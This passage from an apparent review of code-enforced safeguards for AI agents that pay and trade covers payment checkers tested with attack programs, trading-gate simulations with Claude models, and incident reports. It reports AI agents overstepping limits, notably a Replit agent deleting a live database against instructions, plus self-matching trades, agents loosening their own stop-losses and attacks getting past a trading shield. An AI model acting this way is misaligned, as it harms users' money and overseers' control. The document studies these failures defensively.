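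| Check | Unauthorised objects accepted | Share of 1,680 |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of the intended payment | 840 | 50% |
| Address allowlist | 646 | 38% |
| Simulation and a search for leftover allowances | 630 | 38% |
| Displayed fields | 570 | 34% |
| Displayed fields and expiry | 295 | 18% |
| Displayed fields and expiry, safer object types only | 175 | 10% |
| Closure | 0 | 0% |

The address allowlist, which also checked the amount, asset and chain, wrongly rejected 108 of the 450 authorised objects. Closure rejected none of them.

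x402's own verification applied to 780 of the unauthorised objects. It accepted 120 when its requirements came from the buyer's mandate and 690 when the seller had written them. The code was the same in both cases, so the difference came entirely from who had set the standard.

A search for leftover allowances would catch the coffee permit, but not a deadline that is too late or a delegation that remains valid after its first use, because neither of those leaves an allowance behind.

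You and colleagues emphasise the 265 unauthorised objects that passed both the field-and-expiry check and the address allowlist. These vary in seriousness:

- 90 let the shop choose where to send the money, and some also had no end date for spending.
- 30 were pairs of signatures that could pay twice for one purchase.
- 90 allowed a payment before the mandate began.
- 55 exceeded the cap by a few of the token's smallest units, each of which is a millionth of a dollar for USDC.

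One of the 90 that let the shop choose was a permit for 285.09 USDC. Its deadline was about 31 hours after signing, and the mandate expired after about 46 hours. An attack program submitted the permit immediately and moved the full amount to the attacker's address 30 days after the mandate expired.

The second-to-last check in the table, which is much simpler than Closure, would have stopped all 90. It accepts only object types that can satisfy a mandate, then compares their fields and expiry. The 175 unauthorised objects it let through were the 30 double payments, the 90 early starts and the 55 tiny overruns. Fireblocks' *x402 protocol reference* describes a deployed agent with a similar restriction, which signs only two of the four payment mechanisms that its facilitator settles. However, the check also rejected all 60 harmless approvals for Permit2, which some x402 payments need for their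 initial setup.

It is also debatable whether all 90 are harmful. A shop can send its money anywhere after a sale, so a buyer who trusts the shop may not care which address receives the payment first. Under a looser definition that treats such transfers as payments to the shop, 60 of the 1,680 objects became acceptable. Permits still failed because the allowance never expires.

The amount in an object can also be a poor guide to the possible loss. If an agent uses 18 decimal places for USDC instead of six, a $25 payment becomes $25 trillion. A transfer authorisation with this error fails harmlessly because the wallet doesn't hold enough money, but an allowance with the same error lets the spender take everything in the wallet.

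The team chose the kinds of error and generated 30 objects for each suitable object type. Nobody has measured how often agents or sellers produce these errors, so none of these percentages estimates how often a real wallet would make a mistake.

### How independent the test was

You et al. wrote the checker, the errors and the attack programs, so an attack they didn't think of could be missing from all three. They tried to reduce this risk by testing a sample of 71 objects with a fuzzer, which automatically generates and tries large numbers of inputs. For each object, the fuzzer did 64 runs of 200 steps, generating its own sequences of submissions, payments and waiting times.

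The fuzzer found a forbidden transfer for 49 of the 56 unauthorised objects in the sample, and none for the 15 authorised ones. Five of the seven it missed could be exploited only by a payment made in a narrow period, sometimes a single second, or by a payment just above the cap. The fuzzer could easily miss a similar flaw in an object that Closure had accepted. It also reused the team's code for submitting objects and spending allowances, so a mistake in that code would have affected both sets of attacks.

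The team also used mutation testing, which measures whether a test can detect errors in a program. They made 22 altered versions of Closure, each with one rule weakened. For example, one version counted only the larger of two signatures instead of adding them, and it accepted 60 unauthorised objects. Fifteen versions made at least one wrong decision. Another six made the right decisions but differed from the original in their stated reasons or under the looser definition. The remaining version behaved the same as the original.

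The mutation results show that the 2,130 objects test nearly all of Closure's existing rules, but they can't show whether Closure is missing a rule.

During development, Closure and the attack programs sometimes gave different results for the same object. You and colleagues traced every disagreement to an error in the test software. In one case, the attack programs had not tested spending a periodic allowance in every period. Fixing these errors improved the test, but comparing results could not reveal a transfer that both Closure and the attack programs missed.

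You and colleagues also prove that Closure never accepts an object that permits a forbidden transfer, provided that the registered contracts work as described and the wallet has no other risky permissions outstanding, such as an old, forgotten allowance. The attacks tested the first condition on mostly original contract code, with a few substitutions, including a stand-in for the USDC contract.

### What the wallet has to add

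Closure needs a mandate written in blockchain terms, but AP2's payment mandate has no field for a payee's wallet address or a token contract, so the wallet has to translate the merchant's name into an address and the dollars into a token amount. You et al. assume it can do this using trusted registries. If a fraudster has replaced Bean & Byte's address in such a registry, Closure will accept a payment to the fraudster and reject one to the real shop. This is again the problem of shared evidence, which better analysis of the contract code can't solve.

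The wallet also has to consider delays. Closure's rule for an ordinary token transfer assumes that the transfer happens as soon as the wallet signs it. But the transfer may be delayed, and because it has no expiry date, it could happen after the mandate ends. Thirty of the 450 authorised objects were ordinary transfers and would fail the definition without this assumption. You et al. recommend that when a mandate has a deadline, wallets refuse ordinary transfers and instead use a payment method that enforces it.

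You et al. connected Closure to x402's reference software and completed two test purchases of 25 USDC, one with a transfer authorisation and one through Permit2. In the Permit2 test, Closure then refused to sign for 25 USDC to another payee and for 26 USDC to the approved shop, even though the buyer had 75 USDC left and the software's own limit was 40. The reported tests don't include a second request for 25 USDC to the same shop, which would double the approved total. To catch repeated requests like this, a checker needs to keep a running total.

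Closure can add up what two signatures permit if it receives them as a pair, but its guarantee doesn't cover signatures the wallet gave earlier. AP2 forbids an agent from presenting an open mandate again unless the previous attempt has produced a rejection receipt, and its optional budget limit requires the verifier to add up past payments. A wallet that uses Closure should keep its own running total of past payments, because a faulty or manipulated agent might not follow AP2's rule against presenting a mandate again.

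## Market simulations of order limits for trading agents

US stockbrokers already have to keep running totals like those a payment wallet needs. Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually called the market access rule, applies to brokers that can trade directly on an exchange, including when they give customers that access. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced the rule before language models could trade, and the rule's wording doesn't distinguish between orders from people and software.

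### What brokers must already check

Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a broker's controls must be reasonably designed to reject:

- orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, "in the aggregate" for each customer and for the broker itself
- orders beyond appropriate limits on price or size, tested "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time"
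- orders that look like duplicates
- orders for securities that the customer may not trade.

The broker chooses the figures, and its chief executive must certify the controls every year. The broker must also keep them under its "direct and exclusive control", with a narrow exception for customers who are registered brokers themselves. A company that supplies a trading agent therefore can't take over these checks.

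Even checking for duplicates is harder than it sounds, because traders routinely split a large purchase into identical small orders. A lost reply can also cause an accidental second order, as with the payment to Harlow Print. A gate that examines only the orders can't distinguish the two cases unless each intended order has its own number, which the agent reuses when it retries.

The EU's counterpart for firms that trade by algorithm is a 2017 regulation known as RTS 6. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), a simulation study of trading agents, cites its provisions on testing methods, the adequacy of surveillance and the replay of past orders. A companion regulation, RTS 9, covers the ratio of unexecuted orders to completed trades. Checking that ratio requires a record of earlier orders, as does checking the US rule's aggregate threshold.

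US regulators have so far mostly applied existing rules to agents. FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, first discussed the risks of AI agents in its annual report of December 2025 (Debevoise, *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report*, 2025). It later warned that a badly designed objective can lead an agent to act against investors' interests (summarised in Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI*). Firms remain responsible for supervising their agents, but FINRA added no requirements specific to them. In October 2026, a senior SEC official told investment advisers not to "wait for regulators to hold your hands" (Jarvis, *SEC Official Tells Advisers Not To Wait For AI Guidance*, 2026).

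In June 2026, seven Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC 13 questions about agents at retail brokers, including when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also questioned how brokers describe these products, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?*. Robinhood, for example, states that it doesn't control, supervise or audit the agents its customers connect. Despite this disclaimer, Rule 15c3-5 requires a broker with market access to check orders, whoever or whatever produced them.

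### Six small orders instead of one large one

*Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of trading agents built on language models, notes that studies often mention position limits and emergency stops but rarely describe them in enough detail to reproduce. Nandi and colleagues do describe theirs. They built a simulator of a limit order book, the list of offers to buy or sell at stated prices that no one has accepted yet. The simulator measures quantities in lots, which are fixed amounts of the asset.

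Two of its gates limit how much an account can offer. Both use the reference depth, which is the typical quantity that other traders are offering at the best buying and selling prices:

```
per-order gate:   new order                                <= 2 × reference depth
aggregate gate:   new order + open orders on the same side <= 2 × reference depth
```

Suppose the reference depth is 10 lots, so both limits are 20. The per-order gate rejects an order to buy 60 lots, but it accepts six orders to buy 10 lots each, because it tests each one separately. The aggregate gate, which also applies the per-order limit, accepts the first two 10-lot orders and rejects the third, which would bring the total to 30.

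The total matters because other traders can see the open orders. Sixty lots of apparent demand may push the price up, even if the account cancels every order before anyone accepts it. Placing orders intending to cancel them is called spoofing and is illegal in US markets. An honest trader may place the same orders and cancel them after a change of plan, so the orders alone don't establish intent.

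The aggregate gate runs only when a new order arrives. If other traders withdraw half their offers, the reference depth falls to 5 and the limit to 10, but the account's 20 open lots stay in the market, which is another form of state drift. A broker could repeat the check as the market changes, but it would then have to decide which of the client's orders to cancel.

Both gates also include a limit on the account's total position, and three further rules:

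- The account may have open orders at no more than two prices on each side.
- It may not trade with itself.
- It may not place new orders if it has submitted at least 20 in the past half hour and cancelled more than 90% as many as it submitted.

Nandi and colleagues chose all of these figures for the experiment, and no regulation prescribes them.

### Two Claude models as traders

The simulator also has detectors, which raise an alert if orders that have already reached the market match a suspicious pattern. Nandi and colleagues measured three effects separately: the share of sessions with an alert, how much a gate reduces what a strategy gains from moving the price, and how much honest trading the controls prevent or wrongly flag.

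They then ran 1,680 sessions with two language models, 1,440 with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 240 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each session lasted 12 minutes, and every minute the model received the order book, its own open orders, its trades and the reasons for any rejections. It had one of two legitimate tasks, either to buy 40 lots cheaply or to act as a market maker, a trader that offers to buy and sell at the same time and tries to earn the difference between the two prices. Some prompts also included a one-sentence reminder about proper conduct.

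Neither model triggered an alert in the buying task. In market making, every alert was a self-match, in which the model's new order traded with one of its own earlier orders. A self-match adds to reported trading volume even though nothing changes hands. The table shows the market-making results without a gate and with the aggregate gate. "Two-sided fills" is the average of whichever was smaller, the amount bought or the amount sold.

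| Model and prompt | Gate | Sessions with an alert | Two-sided fills (lots) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, task only | None | 10 of 30 | 22.9 |
| Sonnet, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.1 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | None | 2 of 30 | 20.4 |
| Sonnet, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 30 | 18.7 |
| Haiku, task only | None | 2 of 120 | 13.3 |
| Haiku, task only | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 14.0 |
| Haiku, with reminder | None | 1 of 120 | 10.9 |
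| Haiku, with reminder | Aggregate | 0 of 120 | 10.5 |

Across both prompts, the aggregate gate reduced Sonnet's two-sided fills by 3.2 lots per session (95% interval 1.9 to 4.3), or about 15%. The cap on total quantity seems to explain little of this reduction. Of the gate's 89 rejections, 63 came from the limit on the number of prices, 16 from the ban on self-matches and 9 from the cap. If so, a broker that wanted only to stop self-matches could apply only the ban on them and avoid most of the reduction.

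Rejection counts are an imperfect measure of lost trades, because the simulator records only the first rule an order breaks, and one rejection may matter much more than another. Nandi and colleagues make the same point about their scripted traders. Sonnet had no sessions with the per-order gate alone, so the effect of the cap was not isolated.

The reminder helped Sonnet but not Haiku. It lowered Sonnet's alert rate by 11 percentage points with no clear change in fills. It reduced Haiku's fills by 2.8 lots per session, and Haiku had almost no self-matches to prevent. The test covered only one wording of the reminder and two models from one company, so it is weak evidence about reminders in general. Nandi and colleagues also excluded the 7–8% of sessions in which a model's reply was unreadable, which could have biased the comparisons.

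### When zero alerts are guaranteed

The gates removed every alert in these sessions, but this result was guaranteed because the gate rejects any order that would trade with the account's own open orders, and the detector raises an alert only if such a trade happens. A model that attempted a self-match every minute would also finish with no alerts. A firm would have to count the rejected attempts to learn whether the model had improved.

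The same problem affects the detector for large groups of orders. It raises an alert if an account's open orders near the best price add up to at least three times the reference depth when the account trades on the opposite side. The aggregate gate keeps the total at or below twice the reference depth:

```
most the gate allows:            2 × 10 = 20 lots
least that triggers an alert:    3 × 10 = 30 lots
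```

After the gate accepts an order, trades and cancellations can only reduce its remaining quantity, so a total of 20 can't later become 30. The detector can therefore never raise this alert about orders the gate accepted, whatever the trader intended. Nandi and colleagues prove that this also holds in a changing market, because the detector uses the largest reference depth recorded for any order in the group.

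A scripted trader placed six 10-lot orders. This detector flagged it in all 40 sessions without a gate, in all 40 with the per-order gate, and in none with the aggregate gate. As in Rafy's test with a correct grid model, this result shows only that the aggregate gate applies its own limit.

Whether the cap prevented any gain depended on an assumption about the market. In one version of the simulator, prices move when the imbalance between buying and selling orders exceeds a threshold. Other traders offer 30 lots on each side, so 20 extra lots to buy produce this imbalance:

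```
(50 − 30) / (50 + 30) = 0.25
```

The cap removed all of the scripted trader's gain from moving the price at a threshold of 0.4, but none of it at 0.2.

Automated searches also found strategies that benefited from moving the price without triggering any of the conduct rules. When Nandi and colleagues fitted the price response to one day of Nasdaq data from 2012, the cap lowered the largest gain found by about 44% for Microsoft and 39% for Intel. When only orders near the best price could move the market, the cap lowered that gain by 24% for Intel and not at all for Microsoft. These comparisons are rough because repeated searches gave different results.

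### False alerts and the cost to honest traders

Nandi and colleagues also trained a statistical detector on features of each session, such as the share of orders the account cancelled. It flagged all 2,400 test sessions that used the strategies from the main search. But its training examples came from the same family of strategies, so this result is weak evidence that it would catch other kinds of manipulation.

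The detector also flagged 15 of 100 sessions by a large, legitimate market maker, but none of 400 sessions by four other honest traders. A six-and-a-half-hour trading day contains about 32 sessions of this length, so at the same rate, one such market maker would produce about five false alerts a day for somebody to investigate. Combining the detector with the conduct rules and a test of the ratio of orders to trades increased the false alerts to 23 of 100 without catching any more of the searched strategies.

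The rule against frequent cancellation had a larger effect on this market maker, which constantly replaces its offers as prices change. In 12-minute sessions, the full aggregate gate reduced its average volume from 60.5 lots to 51.8. In one-hour sessions, it reduced the volume from 300.6 lots to 74.4, a loss of 75%, because the rule repeatedly blocked the account. A firm that tested this gate only in short sessions would badly underestimate the lost volume.

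Lost volume can also overstate the harm. A more patient market maker lost 31% of its volume under the cap with no detectable change in profit, and it held a smaller average position. A broker that tunes its limits should therefore measure profit and unfinished orders as well as volume.

### Five hard limits in prediction markets

In a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, or $1 if it doesn't. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, describe Raven-Agent, which trades such contracts on the site Polymarket. A language model can estimate the probabilities, but ordinary code decides how much to stake and enforces five limits:

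- a maximum for each trade
- a maximum for all open positions together
- a maximum for all contracts on the same event
- a stop-loss, which closes a position after it has lost a set fraction of its cost
- a halt on new positions once the whole account has fallen too far from its peak.

The limit for each event reduces the risk of losing several related bets at once, which the limit for each trade does not address. Polymarket offered separate contracts on whether crude oil would reach $100, $105, $110 or $120 by the end of March 2026. Suppose an agent may stake up to $500 on each trade and bets $500 against each of the four outcomes. Every bet is within the limit, but if oil reaches $120, the agent loses all four bets, or $2,000. A $500 limit for the event would allow only the first bet.

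Hard limits also protect against the agent's overconfidence. In one archived decision, the market put the chance that oil would stay below $100 at 34.6%, but Raven-Agent estimated 82%. Its staking formula bets a quarter of the amount that would maximise long-run growth if the estimate were right:

```
1/4 × (0.82 − 0.346) / (1 − 0.346) = 18.1% of the account
```

For a $10,000 account, that is about $1,810. The formula uses the agent's own estimate, so an overconfident agent bets more. A fixed maximum doesn't depend on the estimate, so it limits the loss even when the estimate is badly wrong.

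Wang and colleagues tested Raven-Agent by replaying archived decisions with the same forecasts and prices but different trading rules. Betting $10 on every forecast that looked profitable lost 10.7% of the money staked over 58 trades. Adding Raven-Agent's filters and limits cut the number of trades to 42 and the loss to 4.7%. The 95% intervals for the two returns overlap widely (−24.7% to +3.2% and −20.6% to +11.5%), so the improvement could be due to chance. The full system gained 15.9%, but it differed from the version that lost 4.7% only in how much it staked on each trade.

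The replay can't show how much the five limits contributed, because the same layer also rejected trades for old data, low confidence or too few other traders, and the results don't separate the effects of these filters from those of the limits. The replay also held every position until the event was decided or the test ended, so the stop-loss never operated.

Wang and colleagues also cite *Prediction Arena*, in which six language models traded on real prediction markets for 57 days with $10,000 each. The models often ignored the risk advice in their prompts, but the limits in code held, including a cap of 15% of the account on any one market. The cap limited the size of each bet but didn't stop the models from making bad ones, and all six lost between 16% and 31%.

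### A shield that changes the order

Some gates reduce an order instead of rejecting it. *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* (Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield for agents that trade crypto perpetual futures, which are contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and have no expiry date. Traders often use leverage to hold positions larger than their own funds. At a leverage of five, a trader with $1,000 can hold a $5,000 position, and a 10% fall in the price would cost them $500, half of their own money.

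The shield returns "allow", "limit" or "block". In the worked example, an agent requests 5x leverage and a position half its normal maximum, and accepts a price up to 0.8% worse than expected. The market is unusually volatile, and the request comes from an add-on of doubtful origin. The shield reduces the leverage to 1x, the position to 20% of the maximum and the price tolerance to 0.3%. It also makes the agent wait two minutes before trading again.

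The shield calculates its maximum position by multiplying a default by a factor for market conditions and another for trust in the software that produced the order:

```
1.0 × 0.5 (volatile market) × 0.4 (low trust) = 0.20
```

Borjigin and colleagues prove that the most a position can lose in one step is the limit on its size times the most each unit can lose in that step. If the position is capped at $10,000 and the price can't fall by more than 5%, the maximum loss is $500. They measure this loss against holding no position, which isn't always the safe choice.

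Suppose a client owns $100,000 of a currency on another exchange and asks the agent to sell $100,000 of futures to protect against a fall in price. If the shield reduces the order to $20,000, the client remains exposed on $80,000. A gate that changes orders should at least report the change, so that the client doesn't assume the full $100,000 is protected.

The team replayed three months of Bitcoin and Ether futures prices from 2025, with and without the shield. The account's largest fall from its peak was 46.4% without the shield and 3.2% with it. Smaller positions alone would produce much of this improvement, since cutting every position to a tenth would cut losses by roughly 90% even if the shield never recognised a bad order. Running the same strategy with every position reduced by the same fraction would be a useful comparison.

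The shield did less well at stopping attacks. An attack counted as successful if an order outside the permitted scope or limits still reached the trading program. With the shield, 72.8% of attacks still succeeded, down from 100%, although the paper describes the limits as impossible to bypass. The team had tuned the settings to keep attack success at or below 80%, which is a very loose target for a system that protects real money.

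The shield blocked no legitimate orders in this test. But an order that the shield cut to a fifth of its size doesn't count as blocked under the looser of the paper's two definitions. Three of the five researchers work at True Trading, a trading company, so independent tests would be more convincing.

### A misread instruction within every limit

Suppose a client with $60,000 in an account tells an agent to "put 500 into Acme". The client means $500, but the agent orders 500 shares at $40 each, which costs $20,000. The account has enough money, the order is below the $25,000 limit for a single order, and the client is allowed to trade the stock. The order isn't a duplicate, doesn't trade with the client's other orders and uses no leverage. It passes every check despite being 40 times larger than the client intended.

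A lower limit would catch this order, but not an order to sell $500 of Acme when the client wanted to buy. None of TradeGauntlet's alerts would catch that either, because they compare orders with other orders and with the market, not with the client's request. Rashie's proposed proofs of compliance would also miss it if they only prove that orders stay within limits.

Borjigin and colleagues define intended actions as all those that satisfy a written list of permitted tools, risk limits and conditions, and they deliberately leave out the client's words. This definition is easy to test, but it counts a misread order as intended if the order is within the limits. The reported success rate for attacks therefore does not measure such mistakes.

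Retail brokers offer some protection. Coinbase lets customers limit the size of each trade and choose which assets an agent may use, according to Finder's *What happens to your money*. Robinhood sends a notification for every trade, and its support staff can compare the customer's instruction with what the agent did. This argument check happens after the trade, when the price may have moved. Finder also reports that under the terms of all five platforms it reviewed, the customer bears the risk of a bad trade.

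With a mandate like those in AP2, the gate could compare an order with the client's instructions before the trade. The client could confirm a short record such as "buy, Acme, at most 500 US dollars, today", and the gate could then reject an order for $20,000 or an order to sell.

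## Deployed systems and incident reports

Deployed systems reveal failures that nobody thought to simulate. However, researchers can't restart them as they can a simulated market, and they don't know in advance which orders are wrong, because they didn't plant them. *AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trading agent that has run continuously since August 2026. Official reports on older automated systems describe much larger failures. One cost a broker more than $460 million, and another cut off power to about 50 million people.

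### A trading agent with limits in code

AllPath is a personal agent that trades US shares and options in a paper account, which uses live market prices but no real money. An option gives its holder the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price until a certain date, and the price of the option is called the premium. Zhang, the study's first author, operates the system.

The language model works on strategy files but can't place orders directly. The files contain rules such as "sell everything if the price falls below $170". During market hours, ordinary code checks the rules against current prices every 15 to 60 minutes. When a rule's condition is met, the code notifies the operator, requests approval or sends the order, depending on the authorisation level in the file.

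Every order must also pass a gate with fixed limits on its value and the number of trades per day. For option purchases, the gate also limits the premium and the account's total exposure to options.

The value limits never block an order that closes an option position. Suppose the limit is $5,000 per order, and options that cost $4,000 are now worth $7,000. If the limit applied to closing orders, the operator couldn't sell the whole position at once, even if the market were falling. Zhang regards a gate that can stop someone from closing a position as a hazard in itself. TwinGridShield can create a similar hazard by rejecting a command that would relieve an overloaded line.

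AllPath's exemption for closing orders is incomplete because they are still subject to the daily trade limit. A firm that copied the design could reserve a few trades for them. It would also need to check that each "closing" order does no more than close a position. If an account holds 10 contracts, an order to sell 20 closes the position and opens a new one in the opposite direction.

### How the agent changes its own rules

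After the market closes, the language model reviews the day and may propose changes to its strategies. It can't place orders or approve anything in this session. Before a change takes effect, code applies three tests:

- The current file must match, byte for byte, the version the agent worked from.
- The new version number must be higher than the old one.
- The change may affect only the strategy's reasoning and its trading rules. It may not alter who authorises orders or whether the code monitors the strategy.

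If a test fails, the file stays as it was and the proposal returns to the queue.

The first test protects against state drift. For example, the agent might make two proposals from the same file, one
raising a stop-loss price (at which the account sells a falling share) from $140 to $150 and the other editing an unrelated rule. If the operator approves both, the second could restore the $140 price because the agent based it on the old file. A reviewer found a fault of this kind before the software went into use.

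The third test stops the agent from giving itself more authority, but none of the tests checks whether a new rule is sensible. An agent that can't switch off monitoring could still set a stop-loss so far below the market price that it would almost never trigger. When the agent later changed selling thresholds without human approval, it moved four stops closer to the market price and five further away, and the three tests could not show whether either kind of change was sensible.

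The operator can approve a proposal through a link in a notification. Each link covers one proposal, works once and expires after 24 hours. Even a failed attempt uses up the link, so nobody can execute the same approval twice. When a newer proposal from the operator's chat replaces an older one, the older link stops working. Three proposals were replaced this way on 8 September.

The approval page recalculates its figures each time the operator opens it, because they can change a lot in 24 hours. In a demonstration, a rule to buy AMD shares triggers at $154.62, but the page shows a current price of $164.15, up 6.2%.

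Delays did affect the account's trades. One rule was to sell Micron shares above $1,050, but they sold at $1,038. In its notes, the agent attributed this to approval delays of roughly 20 to 120 minutes. Its remedy was to treat each trigger price as a zone extending about 1% either way, which allows for missed prices but doesn't prevent them. A limit order with a minimum price of $1,050, similar to the minimum outcomes in Ghosh's wallet, would have prevented the sale at $1,038.

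### Human approval and automatic approval

From 11 to 27 August, the operator approved or rejected every change the agent proposed in its nightly reviews. From then until 2 October, such changes took effect automatically if they passed the three tests. Changes proposed in the operator's chat with the agent still needed approval, as did some share orders.

| Proposal | Who or what decided | Approved | Rejected | Replaced by a newer proposal |
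|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightly review, first period | Code, then operator | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Nightly review, second period | Code | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| Chat, second period | Code, then operator | 53 | 1 | 3 |
| Share orders needing approval, both periods | Code, then operator | 11 | 1 | 0 |

Both times the operator rejected a nightly proposal, chip shares had risen and the agent had proposed buying more near the current price. The operator believed the industry moves in cycles and preferred to wait for prices to fall. Both proposals were well formed and within the rules, so the code didn't stop them. The rejections don't prove the operator was right, and Zhang doesn't report the account's returns.

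The human operator's review took a median of 8.8 hours across the six nightly proposals, one of which was pending for 80.7 hours over a weekend. Automatic changes took effect within about two minutes.

The code rejected none of the proposed changes in either period, partly because the system had already checked the form of each proposal when the agent made it. The agent added 19 rules automatically, without approval, and the operator later removed 11 of them, after a median of eight days. On 31 August, for example, the agent added the same kind of exit rule for options to four strategies, and the operator removed all four rules on 8 September.

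Zhang warns that removing a rule doesn't prove it was wrong, since the operator may have reorganised a strategy for other reasons. But any wrong rules were in force for about a week before anyone removed them. The system had one more safeguard, which would have restored human approval if the account had fallen too far from its peak. The account never fell that far, so this safeguard remains untested.

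### Agent errors that passed the checks

One of AllPath's errors was a hundredfold mistake like the one in the payment to Harlow Print, but in a limit. A strategy for Nvidia shares allowed further purchases while the position was below "12", intended to mean 12% of the account. The code measured positions as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200% and the limit had no effect. The language model found the error in a nightly review, and the operator approved a correction. A structural check could also have caught it by requiring every such limit to be between 0 and 1.

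In another case, all four live strategies had the status "draft" for days. The code doesn't monitor drafts, so their stop-loss rules could not trigger, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. The gate couldn't catch this because it checks orders, and these strategies produced none. The operator eventually noticed, and unmonitored strategies now carry a permanent warning label.

A third error involved option orders sent while the market was closed. The broker replied with a success code but no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted and marked five single-use rules as spent, although no orders existed. The operator found the error by reading the log. AllPath now treats a reply without an order number as an error.

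The exemption for closing orders didn't help when a program that AllPath needed to trade options went missing. The agent had already sold the shares, and for two and a half hours it tried and failed to close the related option position.

Zhang lists 20 faults and incidents. Six appeared in operation, and a reviewer told to attack the software found 13 before release. One of those 13 could have caused the same order to execute twice. The remaining item is the rule that stops the agent from changing its own authority.

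This single deployment can show that such failures happen and that a person may reject proposals that pass every test in code. Market conditions changed between the two periods, so the results can't establish which approval policy is safer. The study also lasted only seven and a half weeks, used no real money, and had one operator, who evaluated his own decisions. Readers can check the daily trades in a public journal, but the internal records behind the counts are private.

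A more widely reported error occurred in July 2025, when a coding agent from Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor who was testing it. Lemkin had told the agent not to make changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

Lemkin's instruction was only text that the model could fail to follow, so it was not a gate. Separating the test and live databases is a stronger protection if the agent has no credentials for the live one. A command meant for the test database then can't delete live data, however the model interprets its instructions.

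### Knight Capital's correct orders

The next four incidents show how checks fail. None involved a language-model agent, so they are not evidence of how often agents make mistakes, but a missing limit or a faulty price feed can let a wrong command through whether a person, an ordinary program or an agent sent it.

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, it lost more than $460 million because of a software fault that lasted about 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces the fault to the router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges.

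Knight had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers, but a technician missed the eighth. On that server, a setting in the new orders activated an old program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it bought or sold and stopped when an order was complete. Knight had moved the counting function in 2005 without retesting the program, so the server did not stop sending orders. It produced about 4 million trades covering 397 million shares from 212 customer orders.

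Knight checked for mistaken orders before they reached the router. The 212 customer orders were correct, so they passed these checks. No check after the router compared outgoing orders with incoming ones. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete but didn't pass this information to the router.

Two other controls failed to stop the orders. A limit on prices didn't apply to these orders because they had arrived before the market opened. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it didn't stop new orders. Staff had to watch the account on a screen that didn't show the limit and lagged when trading was heavy.

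Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the old program. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. During the incident, technicians removed the new code from the seven working servers, which activated the old program there too.

The approved orders were correct, but software later in the process repeated them, as happened with the double payment to Harlow Print. Knight needed a check immediately before orders left the firm to compare the total sent with the total approved. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

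Knight had already lost nearly $7.5 million because of bad data in October 2011, when one trading desk kept using data from a weekend test to produce real price quotes on Monday morning. Knight changed the system involved but still had no way to test whether its systems were using stale data.

### Citigroup's 711 warnings

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London-based broker wanted to sell $58 million of European shares but entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to roughly $444 billion. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how the order got through a series of checks.

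The first check was the trader's own. One field on the screen multiplied the number of units by their price, but the price feed had failed and the software used −1 instead. The field therefore showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the correct total, but the trader didn't look at them. AllPath handled a similar fault more safely, because its code rejected an unusable closing price from its price feed.

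A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, with only 18 visible at a time. According to the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), 65 were hard blocks, which the trader couldn't override. The rest were soft warnings, and the trader overrode them all with one click, without scrolling down. One soft warning concerned the basket's total value, the most important figure, but because the price was missing, it showed only that the total could not be found.

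A final box showed the correct remaining total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The table shows what happened to the order.

| Stage | Approximate value |
|---|---|
| Original order | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks on individual shares | $248 billion |
| Refused by the next trading system | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading had begun | $163 billion |
| Sold before the trader cancelled the rest | $1.4 billion |

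Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken order but still lost $48 million. Several European share indices fell briefly during the sales, one by just over 4% within five minutes. The firm avoided a larger loss partly because its software was spreading the sales over the day. The trader noticed a problem after about 11 minutes and cancelled the order about three minutes later, after several attempts.

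The FCA found that a hard limit on total order size would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced one in 2013, but the London desk had none, and Citigroup later added a $4 billion limit there. The new limit would have stopped this order, but it is 69 times the intended $58 million, so an order with one extra zero would still pass. An argument check could be stricter. The trader was trying to offset part of a position of about $1.075 billion from a client's trade, so software could have rejected any offsetting order larger than that.

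Citigroup had also loosened a control that suspended trading in a share once its price had moved by a set percentage. The firm raised this percentage from 5% to 15% during the market turmoil of March 2020 and didn't review it until after the incident. A firm that relaxes an agent's limits in an emergency should therefore set a date for reviewing them.

The regulators fined Citigroup a total of about £61.6 million. The PRA also criticised the firm for testing each system separately instead of following an order through all of them. *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that firms using language models in financial systems should test the whole application, including its data, tools and procedures for escalating problems, and test it again after changing the model.

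### Missing line data in the 2003 blackout

On 14 August 2003, a blackout spread across parts of the United States and Canada. It shows what can happen when the tools a gate would use to check grid commands fail, although no mistaken command started the blackout.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout* focuses on northern Ohio, where FirstEnergy ran the grid and a regional coordinator, MISO, oversaw its reliability. At 15:05, a FirstEnergy transmission line hit a tree and switched off. MISO received a signal that circuit breakers had opened, but its software didn't link those breakers to the line, so its operators didn't recognise that the line was out.

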